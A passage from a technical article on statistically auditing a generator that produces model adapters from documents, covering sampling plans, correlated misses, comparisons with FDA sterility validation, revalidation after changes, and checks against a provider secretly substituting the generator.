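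That estimate is too optimistic, because both audits tend to miss flaws with the rare trigger. Both miss such a flaw with probability 0.7 × 0.905 = 0.63, and they almost never both miss any other kind, so the average probability that both miss a flaw is about 0.32. This makes the probability that the generator has a flaw 1.6%. An auditor with a limit of 1% who relied on the optimistic estimate would have accepted the generator by mistake.

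Correlated misses can also make the results in the last column of the table less certain than they appear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that neither the inspector nor the model that judges the answers would recognize the flaw as a flaw. Both may think it normal for an assistant to recommend a brokerage, for example. Even if the flaw shows on one question in 1,000, clean results can't lower its probability below 0.5%, however many questions the auditor asks. A different judge, or a person who reads a few hundred of the answers without knowing what the inspector looked for, would help more than another million questions.

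### A full audit on a fixed budget

The auditor should inspect the generator first and use the findings to choose which networks and questions to test. But the tests then tend to cover what the inspection already covered, which makes both audits more likely to miss the same problems, so part of the sample should be chosen at random.

Suppose the auditor has 200 GPU-hours for a document generator that takes 0.2 seconds per adapter, and each test question takes one second. The auditor could spend the time as follows:

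| Step | Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Ask 72,000 questions with only the shared block added to the base model; run the encoder on edited documents | 30 |
| Sample at random | Test 473 networks with 200 questions each | 26 |
| Sample suspected strata | Test 29 networks from each of 20 strata with 200 questions each | 32 |
| Compare | Run the base model on the failed questions; train ten ordinary adapters as a reference | 2 |
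| Return to the generator | Search for causes; test 200 new networks | 50 |
| Confirm | Test 473 new networks from the permitted conditions | 26 |
| Reserve | Follow up anything unexpected | 34 |

The auditor fixes the acceptance rule in advance. With a tolerable prevalence of 1%, the rule allows one failure among the 473 random networks. The auditor also checks 29 networks per stratum, to catch a flaw that affects a tenth of the stratum.

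Each network gets 100 common questions and 100 new random ones. Together, the two samples contain 105,300 random questions, enough for a 95% chance of finding a universal flaw that shows on one question in 35,000. They would probably miss the one-in-a-million flaw, so the auditor has to rely on the inspection to find it.

Suppose all the networks pass except one of the random networks and 12 of the 29 generated from documents longer than any in training. The auditor first gives the base model the same documents in its prompt. If the base model answers correctly, the generator is probably at fault. The auditor then examines the generator to find out why long documents cause failures, for example by changing the position tags or scaling down the adapter.

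The single random failure deserves as much attention, because it may come from a stratum that nobody thought of. For example, the network might have been generated from a document saying that a well-known company has changed its name, but still use the old one. The auditor can generate 100 networks from documents that contradict familiar facts and 100 from similar documents that don't. If 40 networks in the first group fail and none in the second do, the auditor has found a conditional flaw that would have been hard to identify from the random sample alone.

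The auditor could have accepted the generator without restrictions if the random sample and all the strata had passed and the probability of a hidden flaw had been below the agreed limit. If the failures occur only under conditions that the service can recognize, the auditor can accept the generator with restrictions. Otherwise, the auditor should reject it.

Restricting document length is easy because software can count tokens. Recognizing a document that contradicts what the base model learned is much harder, so the auditor has to measure how often the filter fails. Suppose such documents make up 2% of requests and half of their networks are flawed, for a prevalence of 1%. A filter that stops 95% of these documents lowers the prevalence to about 0.05%. That rate may be acceptable when the error is a wrong company name, but not when it is a wrong drug dose.

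The auditor also needs a new sample after choosing the restrictions. The auditor can always choose restrictions that exclude every failure seen so far, so the old sample will look clean even if the restrictions achieve nothing. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of wrongly accepting a restriction. If a developer proposes ten restrictions that each leave 1% of networks failing, and the test has a 5% chance of passing each one, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample for each.

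### How drug regulators divide the work

Manufacturers of sterile drugs have a similar problem, because they can't test every vial they sell. A common sterility test uses 20 units from a batch. If 1% of the units are contaminated, the test detects this with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which matches a table from the testing company Nelson Labs. In an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004), a batch of 10,000 units with 0.1% contamination passes the test 98% of the time.

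This is one reason regulators require manufacturers to validate the process as well as test the product. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) describes three stages in which the manufacturer designs the process and learns what makes its products vary, shows that the process works at commercial scale, and then monitors it for as long as production continues. Sampling is heavier in the second stage than in routine production, and the FDA recommends keeping it at that level until the manufacturer has enough data to justify less. The guidance also calls for special attention to process controls when sampling or testing can't readily detect a defect, as with microbial contamination.

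Manufacturers who fill sterile containers validate the process with a media fill. Staff run the production line with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, keep the filled units warm for at least 14 days and look for microbial growth. The FDA suggests starting with 5,000 to 10,000 units per run, with at least three consecutive successful runs for a new line and further runs every six months. In a run of that size, one contaminated unit is grounds for an investigation, and two are grounds for revalidating the line. The runs should include shift changes, stoppages and the effects of operator fatigue, much as an auditor of a generator includes difficult strata.

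Three clean runs of 10,000 units would put the contamination rate below about one in 10,000 by the rule of three, if the units were independent. The standard for products sterilized in their final containers is far stricter: the chance that a microbe survives should be at most one in a million, according to *1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia. Showing this by sampling would take about three million clean units. Manufacturers instead place temperature sensors and known quantities of test microbes in the sterilizer. Heat kills microbes at a measurable rate, so manufacturers can calculate how many would survive a given treatment. Like planted flaws, the test microbes show whether the process and the measurements work.

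Product testing is still necessary after validation. In its *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), which the 2011 document replaced, the FDA describes heart valves that met every specification for material and size but broke in use. Machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire frame, which led to metal fatigue. Fatigue tests on finished valves could have revealed the problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), which covers veterinary medicines, doesn't allow manufacturers to rely on end-product tests alone to demonstrate sterility. Under certain conditions, it allows parametric release, in which the manufacturer releases a batch based on process measurements.

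The comparison with weight generators fails in several ways. Drug batches are supposed to be uniform, but a generator is supposed to make a different network for every condition. In its 1987 guideline, the FDA considers validation of limited use for products made individually and expects much more extensive testing of the product itself. By this reasoning, a network for a high-stakes use should get its own test even if its generator has passed an audit.

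Drug manufacturers also control their ingredients and understand why their process works. A generator's users, some of whom may be hostile, write its conditions, and no theory predicts how many flaws survive in the generated weights. An inspection therefore can't support a figure like one in a million the way temperature measurements can.

In other respects, the auditor of a generator has an easier job. Testing a network doesn't damage it, whereas a sterility test uses up the vial. The auditor can generate extra networks from any condition within seconds, while a media fill takes at least two weeks. A generator's weights also don't wear out, so the auditor doesn't need to repeat the audit every six months if neither the system nor its use has changed.

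### What voids an approval

An approval covers one version of the generator, with one base model, on one distribution of conditions. Under the FDA's 1987 guideline, the extent of revalidation depends on what has changed, and manufacturers do not always have to repeat the whole validation. No comparable rules seem to exist for weight generators, but the auditor can work out which evidence depends on the part that changed.

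| Change | What still holds | What the auditor must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The test questions and the list of suspected strata | The inspection of every changed part, and the whole sample |
| New base model | Findings about generator components whose weights are unchanged | The whole sample, the comparisons, and all tests of the shared block |
| New condition encoder | Findings about the shared block alone, and limits that depend only on later layers | The encoder tests, the searches for bad conditions, and the whole sample |
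| Shift in users' conditions | Findings about the generator's weights, and failure rates within strata already tested | The calculation of overall prevalence, and tests of any new kind of condition |
| Substituted generator | Nothing | Everything |

After the generator is retrained, the auditor can save some inspection time by comparing its old and new weights. If only the output layer has changed, the earlier findings about the encoder still hold.

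A new base model can cause problems even if it scores higher on benchmarks. In a similar example from the 1987 guideline, a tablet maker replaces a mixing machine but keeps the old mixing times. If the two machines work differently, some tablets may end up much stronger than others. The developer normally has to retrain at least part of the generator to suit a new base model. Compressing the same base model to save memory also changes its weights, so the auditor should at least repeat the sampling.

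Some calculations still hold with a new encoder. For example, the Internalizer's limit on the length of an adapter row stays the same if the later matrices do. But a "not" that changed the old encoder's output may have no effect on the new one's, and only new tests can show whether it does.

When users' conditions shift, the auditor can sometimes update the result without testing more networks. Suppose 5% of networks made from contracts fail and 0.1% of all others do. If contracts make up 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If they grow to 20%, it rises to about 1.1%, although the generator hasn't changed. The service can monitor the share of each stratum and suspend the approval when the calculated rate passes the limit. The calculation doesn't work for kinds of documents absent from the audit.

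A provider might also pass the audit with one generator, then secretly switch to a cheaper one. If the auditor can read the files on the provider's servers, they can detect any change by comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights with that of the approved version, provided that those files are the ones in use. Detecting a substitution from the outputs alone is harder. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) does this for image generators by training a detector on 100,000 images from the approved generator, then setting its threshold on another 10,000 so that it wrongly rejects about 1% of genuine images. The detector looks for faint traces that a generator leaves in its images, and it outperformed existing methods at detecting substitutions. Yao and Juarez treat any undeclared change to the model or its settings as a violation. They don't claim that the traces are impossible to forge.

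Their detector wouldn't work on adapters, but a simpler check may work for a generator that uses no random noise. The auditor keeps a copy of the approved generator and base model, picks some customers' adapters at random and generates them again from the same documents. The weights should match, apart from small rounding differences. If the provider has used another generator for 1% of customers, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of those adapters, and generating the 299 adapters takes about a minute. The provider must not be able to choose which adapters the auditor checks, or it could use the approved generator for only those.

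These checks require the service to record the condition and generator version used to produce each adapter, and a recall requires the same records. When a media fill fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to consider every drug made on that line since the previous media fill. Under the same rule, a service that issues 400,000 adapters a day would have to consider up to 146 million adapters after a failed yearly check, compared with 12 million after a failed monthly one.
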